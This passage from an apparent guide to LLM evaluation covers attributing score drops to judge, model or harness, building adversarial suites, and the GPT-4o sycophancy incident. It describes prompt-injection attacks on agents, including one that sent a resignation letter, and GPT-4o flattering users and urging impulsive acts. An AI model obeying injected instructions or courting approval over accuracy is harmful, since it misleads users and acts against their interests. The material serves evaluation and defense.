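An uneven fall, like those Xu and Wu found between versions of GPT, is harder to explain when the team also changed something itself that week. In an invented example with made-up figures, an online shop tests its assistant on six suites with 1,000 cases in total. In one week, the team switches to a newer model snapshot and revises the harness, and the judge's provider points the judge's alias at a newer version. In the next run, the assistant passes 912 cases instead of 940, so the overall pass rate falls from 94.0% to 91.2%.

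| Suite | Cases | Passes before | Passes after | New failures | New passes | One-sided *p* | *p* after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 200 | 188 | 172 | 22 | 6 | 0.0019 | 0.011 |
| Decision quality | 150 | 135 | 123 | 19 | 7 | 0.0145 | 0.072 |
| Other four together | 650 | 617 | 617 | | | each above 0.2 | |

The *p*-values come from the paired test that Amazon's researchers used on compressed models. Holm's correction for six suites multiplies the smallest value by six and the next by five. Both suites lost eight points, but only the adversarial suite's *p*-value stays below 0.05 after correction. The decision-quality suite is smaller and its flips were less one-sided, so chance remains a reasonable explanation for its fall. The team should run both versions several more times before it concludes anything about that suite. The judge also changed, so the team can start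 with a test that needs no new outputs from the assistant.

### The judge's share of the decision-quality fall

The old judge passed 135 of the assistant's old outputs, which the team has kept. The new judge passes 124 of those same outputs, so the assistant cannot have caused that difference of 11. The new judge passes 123 of the new outputs, so the fall shrinks from 12 passes to one when the same judge scores both versions. If the old judge is still available under a dated name, the team can check this by having it score the new outputs. It should pass about 134.

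The judge accounts for 11 of the 12 lost passes, but this does not prove that the assistant's decisions are as good as before. If 10% of the cases flip between runs, a suite of 150 cases can reliably detect only falls of about seven points or more. Running each version five times, with the same judge scoring every run, would lower the minimum to about three points if the flips are random.

*Who Drifted* tests a continuous version of this check, in which the current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of outputs that people have already labelled. In tests with known causes, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs with a new judge version and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter judge prompt. But if the product's alarm and the judge's alarm go off close together, the method always attributes the change to the judge. It would miss a real regression that began in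 the same week as a change in the judge, so a team should still compare the old and new outputs under one judge.

### The model's share of the adversarial fall

A program scores the shop's adversarial suite by searching for planted text, so the new judge cannot explain that fall. This leaves the model and the harness as the main suspects. The team runs every combination of the two, including a fresh run of the old pair, and counts the passes:

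| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 188 | 186 |
| **New model** | 174 | 172 |

Changing the model costs 14 passes with either harness, and changing the harness costs two with either model. The model therefore accounts for most of the fall. The team can also calculate the interaction, which is the part of the change that appears only when both components are new:

interaction = both new − only model new − only harness new + both old.

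Here the interaction is 172 − 174 − 186 + 188 = 0. If each change alone had been nearly harmless, with 187 and 186 passes, but the two together had still given 172, the interaction would have been −13, and undoing either change would have recovered most of the loss. A team that tested only one of the changes on its own would then have wrongly cleared it.

These estimates are imprecise. If each comparison has about as many flips as the original one, the 95% range for the model's share is roughly 7 to 21 lost passes. The new harness could have caused anything from nine lost passes to five gained, and an interaction of up to 14 passes in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The data support attributing the fall to the model, but they do not show that the new harness is harmless.

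The gap between two different models can depend heavily on the harness. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) crossed four models with four harnesses and ran each pair four times per task. On 45 hard programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% in the Codex CLI harness but lost by 32% to 63% in the OpenCode harness. Two snapshots of one model are probably more alike than these two models, but a team should still check whether the harness affects them differently.

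The fresh run of the old pair shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness flipped a median of 13% of results, the same as repeating a run unchanged. Swapping the model flipped 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, one model scored 3.4 points lower in one harness than in another, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.024. Over two runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

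Published work does not settle whether the model or the harness is the more likely cause of a fall. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. In one of their examples, six models in the same harness scored within 4.9 points of each other, while changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found the opposite across many benchmarks, where the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. The models in that comparison probably differed more in ability. Neither result predicts how a particular harness revision will affect a particular product, so the team has to measure it.

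Testing three changed components in every combination takes eight scores. If one of the three is the judge, the team needs only four sets of outputs, because both judges can score each set. A harness revision may contain ten edits, and testing all their combinations would take over a thousand runs of the suite, so it is more practical to swap the whole harness first and search through its edits only if the harness caused the fall.

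### When the old snapshot is gone

The team can no longer run all four combinations once the provider withdraws the old model, which can happen in the middle of a project. During the study behind *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider reclassified Claude Sonnet 4 as a "legacy" model and refused all 12 of the study's check requests. The researchers had the model's scores for essays in Portuguese but never got any for essays in English.

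Stored outputs are enough to measure the effect of a new judge, as in the decision-quality suite. They also let a reviewer compare the old and new answers to each case. But the team cannot run them through the new harness, so it cannot separate the harness's effect from the model's. A single stored run also does not show how much the old version's results varied between runs.

A control model can help show whether the harness caused a fall. The team keeps its own copy of an open-weight model and runs it in both the old and the new harness. Because the control has not changed, a fall in its score points to the harness or the test environment. Suppose the control passes 150 of the 200 adversarial cases in the old harness and 148 in the new one. If 20 cases flipped between pass and fail, the true effect could be anything from 11 lost passes to seven gained. Averaging five runs in each harness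 narrows this range to between six lost and two gained, again assuming the flips are random.

Even a precise result for the control may not apply to the product's model. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by eight to nine points with Qwen3.8-27B but led one of them by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The two models were tested on different sets of tasks. If the control's score holds steady, a general fault in the harness is unlikely, but the new harness may still work poorly with the product's own model. Two or three dissimilar controls would give better evidence than one.

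The control's weights and the setup used to run and score it all have to stay fixed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording the exact model files, the chat template, the serving software and its version, the numerical precision, the batching rules, the output length limit and the program that extracts the answer. A copy on a commercial host is a poor control because the host may change any of these without notice. The control also has to pass some cases and fail others. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which calls for a control with every reported score, describes a measure that gave no information about the system because every version scored 100%. The paper estimates that controls and repeats make an evaluation cost two or three times as much as a simple one.

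If a provider's change log records an update on the day the score fell, the update is a more likely cause, but the entry alone does not show that it caused these failures. A log with no entry for that day is weak evidence that nothing changed. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, note that providers do not always publish a log entry when they update a hosted model. Chishti and colleagues add that release notes describe general improvements and leave out effects on a customer's formatting rules or business logic.

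Suppose the shop has lost the old snapshot, the control's score holds steady in the new harness, and the log shows a new model version. The model is then the most likely cause of the fall. This evidence is weaker than the four-way comparison, but it justifies changing the harness to suit the new model or trying another model.

### Grouping the new failures

The team now knows that the model is at fault, but to learn what to fix, it has to find out what the failed cases have in common. Some of the 22 new failures will be accidents, so the team first reruns all 28 flipped cases a few times on both versions. Liu and Han's results show why reruns are needed. They looked at tasks on which two harnesses disagreed in both of two runs. The same harness won both times on five tasks, and the winner changed on seven, which is what chance would produce. When they compared two models in the same way,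 the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

The team then sorts the failures by features that it recorded before the run, such as where the attack was hidden. It counts only the 188 cases that the old version passed, since no others could become new failures. The constructed figures are:

| Where the attack is hidden | Passed before | New failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a document the assistant retrieves | 56 | 16 | 29% |
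| In the user's message | 75 | 3 | 4% |
| In the result of a tool call | 57 | 3 | 5% |

If the hiding place made no difference, about seven of the 22 failures would involve documents, and the probability of 16 or more would be below 1 in 10,000. The new model therefore seems to follow instructions in documents more readily than the old one. A team that sorts the same failures by 20 features will probably find a striking pattern by accident, so it should confirm the finding on fresh cases. The group is also useful as a small, quick suite for testing a fix.

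When a pattern in the failures suggests a cause, changing only that factor tests the explanation. Liu and Han traced OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B partly to responses that hit the output length limit. OpenCode does not ask the model to continue when a response is cut off, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Liu and Han then raised the limit and reran the 73 tasks affected in their first round of runs. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This fits the explanation but, with *p* = 0.076, does not confirm it.

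A feature can be common among failures without causing them. In *When Agents Fail*, the model Kimi K2.7 scored about 12 out of 100 on a set of office tasks in two harnesses, compared with 59 and 70 in the other two. In the two low-scoring harnesses, the model sometimes stated in its reasoning that it would do something and then did nothing. This happened in 40.5% of attempts in one of them and never in the two high-scoring harnesses. It seems to explain little of the gap, though, because within each low-scoring harness the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones. The team should likewise compare how often cases pass with and without the suspected feature.

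Recording how each agent run ended also helps. If the run crashed or timed out, the researchers suggest examining the tool interface, time limits and error recovery. If it ended normally but left nothing the judge could score, the fault is more likely in how the agent finishes and submits its work. If a complete run produced a wrong result, someone should read the agent's steps.

### From the cheapest check to the dearest

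The table orders the checks by the resources they need, based on the sizes of the constructed suites. Rolling back means undoing the team's own change to the harness, and pinning means calling the old model snapshot by its dated name.

| Check | Extra work | If the result is | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the team's logs and the provider's change log | Minutes | Crashed runs or a wrong setting | Fix the fault and rerun those cases |
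| Apply the paired test and Holm's correction | A calculation | No significant fall | Accept for now and watch the next run |
| Read the 41 new failures in the two suites | Hours | The test rejects good outputs | Repair the test and rescore both versions |
| Have both judges score both sets of decision-quality outputs | 300 judgements | The judge explains the fall | Have people label a sample, then repair the judge or restate the old score |
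| Rerun the old pair on the adversarial suite | 200 runs | The old pair now scores lower too | Look for a change in the test environment or serving stack |
| Run the two mixed pairs | 400 runs | The harness is at fault | Roll back |
| | | The model is at fault | Pin |
| Run both versions four more times on decision quality | 1,200 runs | No fall larger than the team can tolerate | Accept the change |
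| Write new cases of the kind that failed | Days | The suite held too few to judge a fix | Extend the suite |

The shop should pin the old snapshot and can keep the new harness for now, since that pair passed 186 adversarial cases. The pair has never served customers, so the shop should run it on the other suites before release. Pinning works only until the old model retires. Before then, the team can change how the harness presents documents to the new model, then test the change on the document cases and on new ones.

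For decision quality, people should label some of the outputs on which the two judges disagree. If their labels match the new judge's, the old score was too high, and the team should restate it as 124 out of 150 rather than repair the assistant.

Several faults can overlap, as they did at Anthropic, so a team should not stop at the first cause it finds. After each finding, it should recalculate how much of the fall remains unexplained. If even one new failure exposes a customer's data, the team should return to the old version the same day and finish the diagnosis afterwards.

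### How published frameworks compare

Badagi and colleagues also advise changing one thing at a time. The team tests a new model with the existing prompts, settles on a baseline, and only then changes the prompts. Doing this would have saved the shop most of its diagnostic work. For diagnosis, they begin with the lowest layer of the system, such as output format and single prompts, and work up to whole tasks, which usually means running the cheapest tests first. But their table of seven symptoms and likely causes lists neither the judge nor chance as a cause, so if the shop followed it, it would look for a fault in the assistant's decisions.

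They recommend investigating any prompt whose score declines by more than 5% over seven days, but give no data for this threshold. The threshold's effect depends on the size of the suite. If a suite has 100 cases and 10% of them flip between two runs, an unchanged system would lose more than five points about 4% of the time. A company that checks 50 prompts this way would get about two false alarms per round. With 1,000 cases, false alarms would almost disappear, but a real loss of three points would not trigger an investigation.

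Chishti and colleagues block an update when any suite misses its threshold. They then adapt the prompt, revise the workflow or switch to a fallback, and test again. This procedure would have stopped the shop's release, but it could also have led the team to rewrite prompts in response to a change in the judge. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and that finding the cause of drift remains an open problem. Zhou has teams rerun the regression set, then accept the update or roll it back. Zhou also tells teams to define decision rules in advance, but leaves the rules to each organisation.

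The evidence for these frameworks does not show how well they find causes. Neither Chishti and colleagues' trial nor Zhou's experience with one product tested this, and Badagi and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary travel assistant. The order of checks in the table above is also untested, and is based only on how much effort each check takes and what it can rule out. *Who Drifted* is a better model for such a trial because it introduced known changes and counted how often the method named the right cause. A team could do the same by having one engineer secretly change a prompt, a judge or a model setting, then seeing whether colleagues can identify the change from the test results.

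## Adversarial suites: adding cases after failures

In the shop example, the new model obeyed hostile instructions in documents more often than the old one, and the adversarial suite had only a few dozen document cases for testing a fix. Once the team has found the cause, it should write more of them. Researchers developed a method for this around 2019, in which people write cases that defeat the current model, the researchers retrain the model on those cases, and the writers try again. The method reliably produces hard cases, but it also biases the suite in ways a team has to allow for.

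### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Paid writers were given a passage and one of these three labels, and tried to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. They saw the model's answer immediately and had five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model was wrong, at least two other people checked the label, and the test sets contain only confirmed errors.

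| Round | Target | Cases collected | Confirmed error rate | Average tries per passage | Target's score on the round's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One BERT model | 18,946 | 18.3% | 3.4 | 0% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 47,460 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 19.3% |
| 3 | Several stronger RoBERTa models | 102,859 | 8.6% | 6.4 | 20.4% |

Writers needed more tries as the models improved. The models' error rate rose slightly in the third round because that round added news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell to 6.9%. Even after training on all three rounds, a RoBERTa model scored only 49% and 44% on the second and third test sets, compared with 93% on an older benchmark of ordinary cases.

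Checking the labels removed many apparent failures. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of cases, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 18.3% of cases. In the later rounds, they confirmed about half of the disagreements. A team that adds every apparent failure to its suite without a second reader could therefore add many faulty cases.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the method into a public platform with four tasks:

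| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The rates are not comparable across tasks because the target models and writing conditions differed. The two papers also probably count errors or attempts differently, since the inference collection consists almost entirely of Adversarial NLI's three rounds, but Nie and colleagues give a different overall rate for those rounds, 9.5%. A failure rate is hard to interpret without an exact account of what its denominator includes.

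Retraining on such cases can improve a model, but slowly. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected cases based on ten passages over 20 rounds. One group of writers worked without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round. For the first four rounds, the first group produced the best training data. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's cases made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the first group's. The comparison is convincing because the researchers tested the models on about 1,000 questions that experts had written without trying to fool a model.

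### The objection that the cases are unfair

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to using the cases one model failed as a benchmark. Such a suite leaves out the cases that model gets right, including those that other models would fail. Another model can therefore score higher by making different mistakes instead of fewer, and the suite would miss a new model's failure at something basic.

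A constructed example shows the size of the bias. Three models each fail 100 of 1,000 ordinary cases. Any two share 40 failures, and all three share 20.

| Suite | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The 100 cases that A fails | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| The 160 cases that A or B fails | 37.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The models are equally accurate, but A scores 60 points below the others on a suite built against A. Building the suite against both A and B removes the gap between those two, but C, which was not used to select cases, still scores higher.

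In Nie and colleagues' results, RoBERTa beat BERT on ordinary cases, 91% to 86%. On the third round's test set, whose writers were trying to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 20% and BERT scored 33%. Both models had been trained on data from the first two rounds. Guessing would also score 33%, so BERT's lead came from RoBERTa's weaknesses, not from any skill of BERT's.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues tested the objection more broadly. They took four existing test sets and used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the easy cases. Stronger filters made the sets harder for nearly every model. On one set, scores that had mostly been between 80% and 90% fell to 45% or less. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. A model usually dropped several places, and never rose, when it had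 done the filtering itself. The filters also disproportionately kept cases on which human labellers had disagreed, so some of the difficulty may come from ambiguous questions.

Kiela and colleagues anticipated much of this. They recommend mixing adversarial cases with ordinary ones, preferably from real use, and writing the adversarial cases against several models with different designs. They also advise testing on every earlier round, since a model can lose abilities it learned before. They concede that nobody can write cases against models that do not exist yet.

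These remedies reduce the bias without removing it. In the constructed example, adding 840 fresh ordinary cases to the 160 hard ones narrows model C's lead from 25 points to four. Using several target models would not solve the problem of ambiguous cases, because Phang and colleagues found it with every filter they tried. Bowman and Dahl would keep an ordinary benchmark for regular use and hold occasional adversarial contests.

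The objection matters less for a team that monitors one product, because the team wants to know whether its own system still has a known weakness, and a suite aimed at that weakness is the right tool. The bias matters again when the team compares models. If the shop used its new document cases to choose between its current model and a rival's, the rival's model would have an unfair advantage. The old snapshot would have the same advantage over the new one, so the shop should use the original 200 cases to decide whether to pin the old snapshot.

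### How developers test agents against hostile instructions

AI developers use a similar cycle to protect agents that read web pages, emails and documents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the cycle used for the agent in the company's Atlas browser. OpenAI trained a separate model to search for hostile content that the agent would obey. In one test, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

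When the search finds a new class of failure, OpenAI trains the agent on it, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed. Its engineers also read the records of these failures to find weaknesses outside the model, such as in monitoring or in the agent's standing instructions. The company can also imitate real-world attacks and feed them into the same process. By December 2025, OpenAI had used this process to produce a new version of the agent and had released it to all Atlas users. But the post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot judge how much it helped.

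OpenAI reports that its automated search found strategies its human testers had missed. Anthropic says that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems. Both companies use human and automated testing, which seems sensible since neither has published a direct comparison.

Anthropic has published rates for its Chrome extension. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and the table gives the share of all attacks that succeeded:

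| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards lowered the rate far more than any change of model did. A team that tests only the bare model would miss most of this protection and any fault in the safeguards.

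Attack success rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The lower measured figure suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios but fail repeatedly in others. A team should therefore fix the number of attempts and record the result for each scenario. Otherwise, an increase in attempts will look like a regression in the model.

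The setting of an attack matters as much. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 (its report on tests of the model), says that all 200 attempts in a coding environment failed. Through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar difference for GPT-5.6. Attacks in the chat itself rarely succeeded, but those that came through tools or outside content succeeded more often.

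The newest figures are much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that resistance to such attacks was the area of agent safety where the model improved most over Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the card's result for browser agents was 0% across 129 scenarios. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

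A model that scores zero on 129 scenarios could still be weak in two or three of every hundred similar ones, and the score covers only the attacks that Anthropic tried. VentureBeat also lists 129 browser environments for Opus 4.8, so Anthropic may have kept the scenarios fixed between the two models, which would make the improvement easier to trust. Comparing companies is harder because they report different things. According to the same overview, OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks on one kind of tool, Meta used a public set of 97 tasks, and Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini.

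### Confirming a failure over repeated runs

If a team collects failures from a single run, many of them will have happened by chance. Suppose a suite has 200 cases and the system passes each 90% of the time. About 20 will fail in any one run. If the team reruns those 20 without changing anything, about 18 will pass. A team that had edited the prompt between runs would probably credit the edit with fixing 18 cases.

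To avoid this, the team should rerun each failed case several times on the same version and leave the run that exposed the failure out of the count. One possible rule is to add a case only if it fails at least three of five fresh runs. The rule has these effects:

| How often the case really fails | Chance that the rule admits it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% |

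The rule would probably admit none of the 20 accidental failures, and applying it would take 100 extra runs. It would also reject most cases that fail 30% of the time, which is acceptable for a clumsy answer but not for a leaked customer record. Microsoft's *Track quality over time*, a page of practical advice without supporting data, recommends treating a failure as noise if it appears once and never repeats. This is too lenient for dangerous failures. A team should keep such a case after a single confirmed occurrence, run it perhaps 20 times on each version, and fail the case if any run fails. Twenty runs would have an 88% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 10% of runs.

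When the team measures a repair, it should likewise run both the old and the new version afresh on the chosen cases.

### Writing variants and harmless near-matches

A confirmed failure is one example of a weakness, and a repair may fix only that example. The shop should therefore write variants that share the suspected feature, here an instruction hidden in a retrieved document, but differ in the type of document, the customer's request and the action the assistant must not take. New documents are more useful than rewordings of one document.

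Starting from real material helps. In the sentiment task, Kiela and colleagues found that writers produced more varied sentences when they edited a real review than when they invented one. A second person should then check each case, seeing only what the assistant will see. Checking adds to the cost. A case for Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two ordinary datasets.

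The shop should keep every valid variant, including those the assistant passes. Adversarial NLI kept only errors in its test sets, so its first target model scored zero by construction. If the shop writes 60 variants to a plan and the assistant passes 30, the 50% pass rate is an estimate of how serious the weakness is. If the shop kept only the 30 failures, the pass rate would be 0% and would appear to improve on the next run through chance alone.

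The suite also needs harmless near-matches, cases that resemble the attacks but that the assistant should help with. For about half of their entries in the last three rounds, the analysts who wrote the hate speech cases made a minimal edit that reversed the correct label. The shop's equivalent might be a product manual with an instruction to hold a button for ten seconds. The assistant should pass this instruction on to a customer who asks how to reset the device.

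Without such cases, a repair that makes the assistant ignore documents altogether would look excellent. Suppose the shop compares two repairs:

| | Attacks resisted, of 60 | Near-matches handled well, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 57 |
| Repair A | 54 | 39 |
| Repair B | 50 | 56 |

On attacks alone, repair A wins. It also spoils 18 ordinary answers, so B is clearly better unless a single successful attack would be very costly. The shop should report the two results side by side and not average them. Developers' own reports pair them too. Anthropic tests Opus 5 on benign requests as well as harmful ones, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. OpenAI drew the difficult requests for this comparison from real use and from human testers. (Cases that turn on judgment, such as when to disagree with a user,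 need a different design.)

### Keeping some cases out of sight

Once engineers use the new cases to guide a repair, a higher score on them may only mean that the repair fits those cases. The same is true when a developer trains its agent on the attacks it has found. The shop should therefore set aside some of the new cases before work on the repair starts, and the people making the repair should not read them. Variants of the same document have to stay on the same side of the split, or the hidden cases will be near-copies of the visible ones.

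Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test sets, so models never trained on their work. They describe the effect of this as negligible, but their table shows a gap after training. Before training on the new data, models scored about the same on these writers' cases as on the whole test set. After training on all three rounds, they scored three to five points lower on them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning how particular people write. A simple safeguard is to have a colleague who wrote none of the visible cases write the hidden ones.

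Suppose the shop shows its engineers 40 of the 60 cases and hides 20. Repair B raises the passes from 20 to 35 on the visible cases and from 10 to 15 on the hidden ones. The improvement extends to the hidden cases, though perhaps not in full. If the hidden passes had stayed at 10, the shop should have suspected that the repair fitted only the visible cases. But in a two-sided paired test, at least six hidden cases would have to flip, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. With only 20 hidden cases, that is a change of 30 percentage points, so the shop should hide more cases if it can write them.

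Each look at the hidden results also makes them a less reliable check, because the team will keep the repairs that happen to do well on them. Using them once per release is better than using them after every edit. When a team publishes results, it should state which tests existed before the repair. OpenAI did so belatedly when it updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

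### The anchor set and the changed mix of cases

Adding hard cases lowers the pass rate even if the system stays the same. Before the extension, the shop's assistant passed 172 of 200 adversarial cases, or 86%. It passed 30 of the 60 new cases, which brings the total to 202 of 260, or 77.7%. Anyone who sees only the total will think the assistant has become about eight points worse.

The original 200 cases prevent this mistake if the shop leaves them unchanged as an anchor set and reports them separately:

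| | Anchor set (200) | New cases (60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extension | 172 (86.0%) | | 86.0% |
| Same assistant, extended suite | 172 (86.0%) | 30 (50.0%) | 77.7% |
| After repair B | 182 (91.0%) | 50 (83.3%) | 89.2% |

The total rises by about three points from the first row to the last, which is less than the repair gained on either the anchor set (five points) or the new cases (33 points). On a chart, the total would drop sharply and then recover, even though the assistant never got worse.

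The suite needs a version number that changes with every addition, removal or edit, and each stored score should include it. A trend line should stop where the version changes. To compare scores across the break, the team runs the same system on the old and new versions of the suite, ideally on the same day. It can also run earlier systems on the new cases. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) made this possible on the Dynabench platform by having researchers submit whole models, not just scores.

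### When to retire a case

Cases that every version passes use up time and money, and Microsoft advises refreshing a suite when the same prompts keep passing. Kiela and colleagues warn against discarding old tests just because new ones exist. A team can follow both pieces of advice by moving the cases that always pass instead of deleting them. A case that has passed 20 fresh runs in a row very likely has a true pass rate above 86%. The shop could move it from the adversarial suite to the regression set, where it would still catch a return of the old fault.

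Removing easy cases also changes the mix. If 40 of the shop's original 200 cases always pass and the team removes them, the same assistant's score falls from 86% (172 of 200) to 82.5% (132 of 160). The anchor set should therefore keep its easy cases until the team has started a new anchor set and run the same system on both.

Deleting a case makes sense if its expected answer has become wrong or it exactly duplicates another case. Leaked cases are a different problem, because a model may pass them from memory. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public security benchmark, OpenAI worried that the material had appeared in its training data and built a replacement from 20 more recent examples. The new set was less likely to have leaked, but it was too small to show anything but large differences between models.

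The team should write down its rule for retiring cases before it sees the next results, and someone who does not know which cases failed should apply the rule.

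## GPT-4o's 2025 update and decision-quality suites

Rules for adding and retiring cases help only with behaviour that some suite already covers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's evaluations had generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured this fault.

### How the update passed its tests

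Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. The model may tailor its answers to the people who rate them instead of improving the answers. Besides flattering users, GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

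The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This would be the kind of interaction the shop tested for. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its post reports no experiment that separates the changes.

Before the release, the company ran four kinds of check:

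| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |
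| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some found it slightly off |

The user trial was a poor check on this update because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A good result could mean that the answers were better or only that the model had learned to please users. A team that tunes a system on one measure needs a different one to judge the result.

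OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not turned that research into release tests. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it. Other teams can look for the same gap by marking each rule in their own policies that no test case covers.

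OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against good scores and a successful trial, and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

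OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. The company also planned an optional early trial for some users and promised to announce even subtle updates.

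All of this comes from OpenAI, which published no scores. Outsiders can't tell how strongly the experts objected or how often they had felt the same about harmless updates. If testers find every second update slightly off, a rule that lets them block a release will also stop many good ones. Within days, a team can get better evidence by asking the testers which conversations bothered them, writing several dozen similar cases and running both versions of the model on them.

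### What a decision-quality case contains

A case about a decision has to state what the system knew and what it could have done. Suppose a customer writes to the shop's assistant that her kettle smells of hot plastic. The written case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Facts available | The customer's message; an order record showing delivery two months ago; a manual that calls the smell normal for the first few boils |
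| Permitted courses | Explain that the smell is normal, ask a question, refund the order, or pass the case to the safety team |
| Right course | Pass the case to the safety team |
| Reason | The kettle is no longer new, so the manual's explanation does not apply, and an overheating part could start a fire |
| Score | Pass if the safety team's queue contains the case at the end, otherwise fail |

The score depends on the assistant's choice, not on the outcome. If one such kettle in 20 has a dangerous fault, an assistant that called the smell normal would avoid harm 19 times out of 20. Scoring by outcome would pass it each of those times, even though it didn't have the information to justify its answer. Escalating is still correct if the safety team inspects the kettle and finds nothing wrong.

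Hindsight can also distort the label. A person who writes a case from a real incident knows how it ended, so the right course may seem more obvious than it was at the time. A second person should therefore choose a course from the listed facts alone.

The written reason lets reviewers see when a label needs another look, for example if the manufacturer revises the manual to say that the smell can last three months. It also lets them score the assistant's explanation separately. An assistant that escalates the kettle complaint because the customer sounded annoyed passes this case but will fail when a polite customer reports the same smell.

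### Recording experts' disagreement

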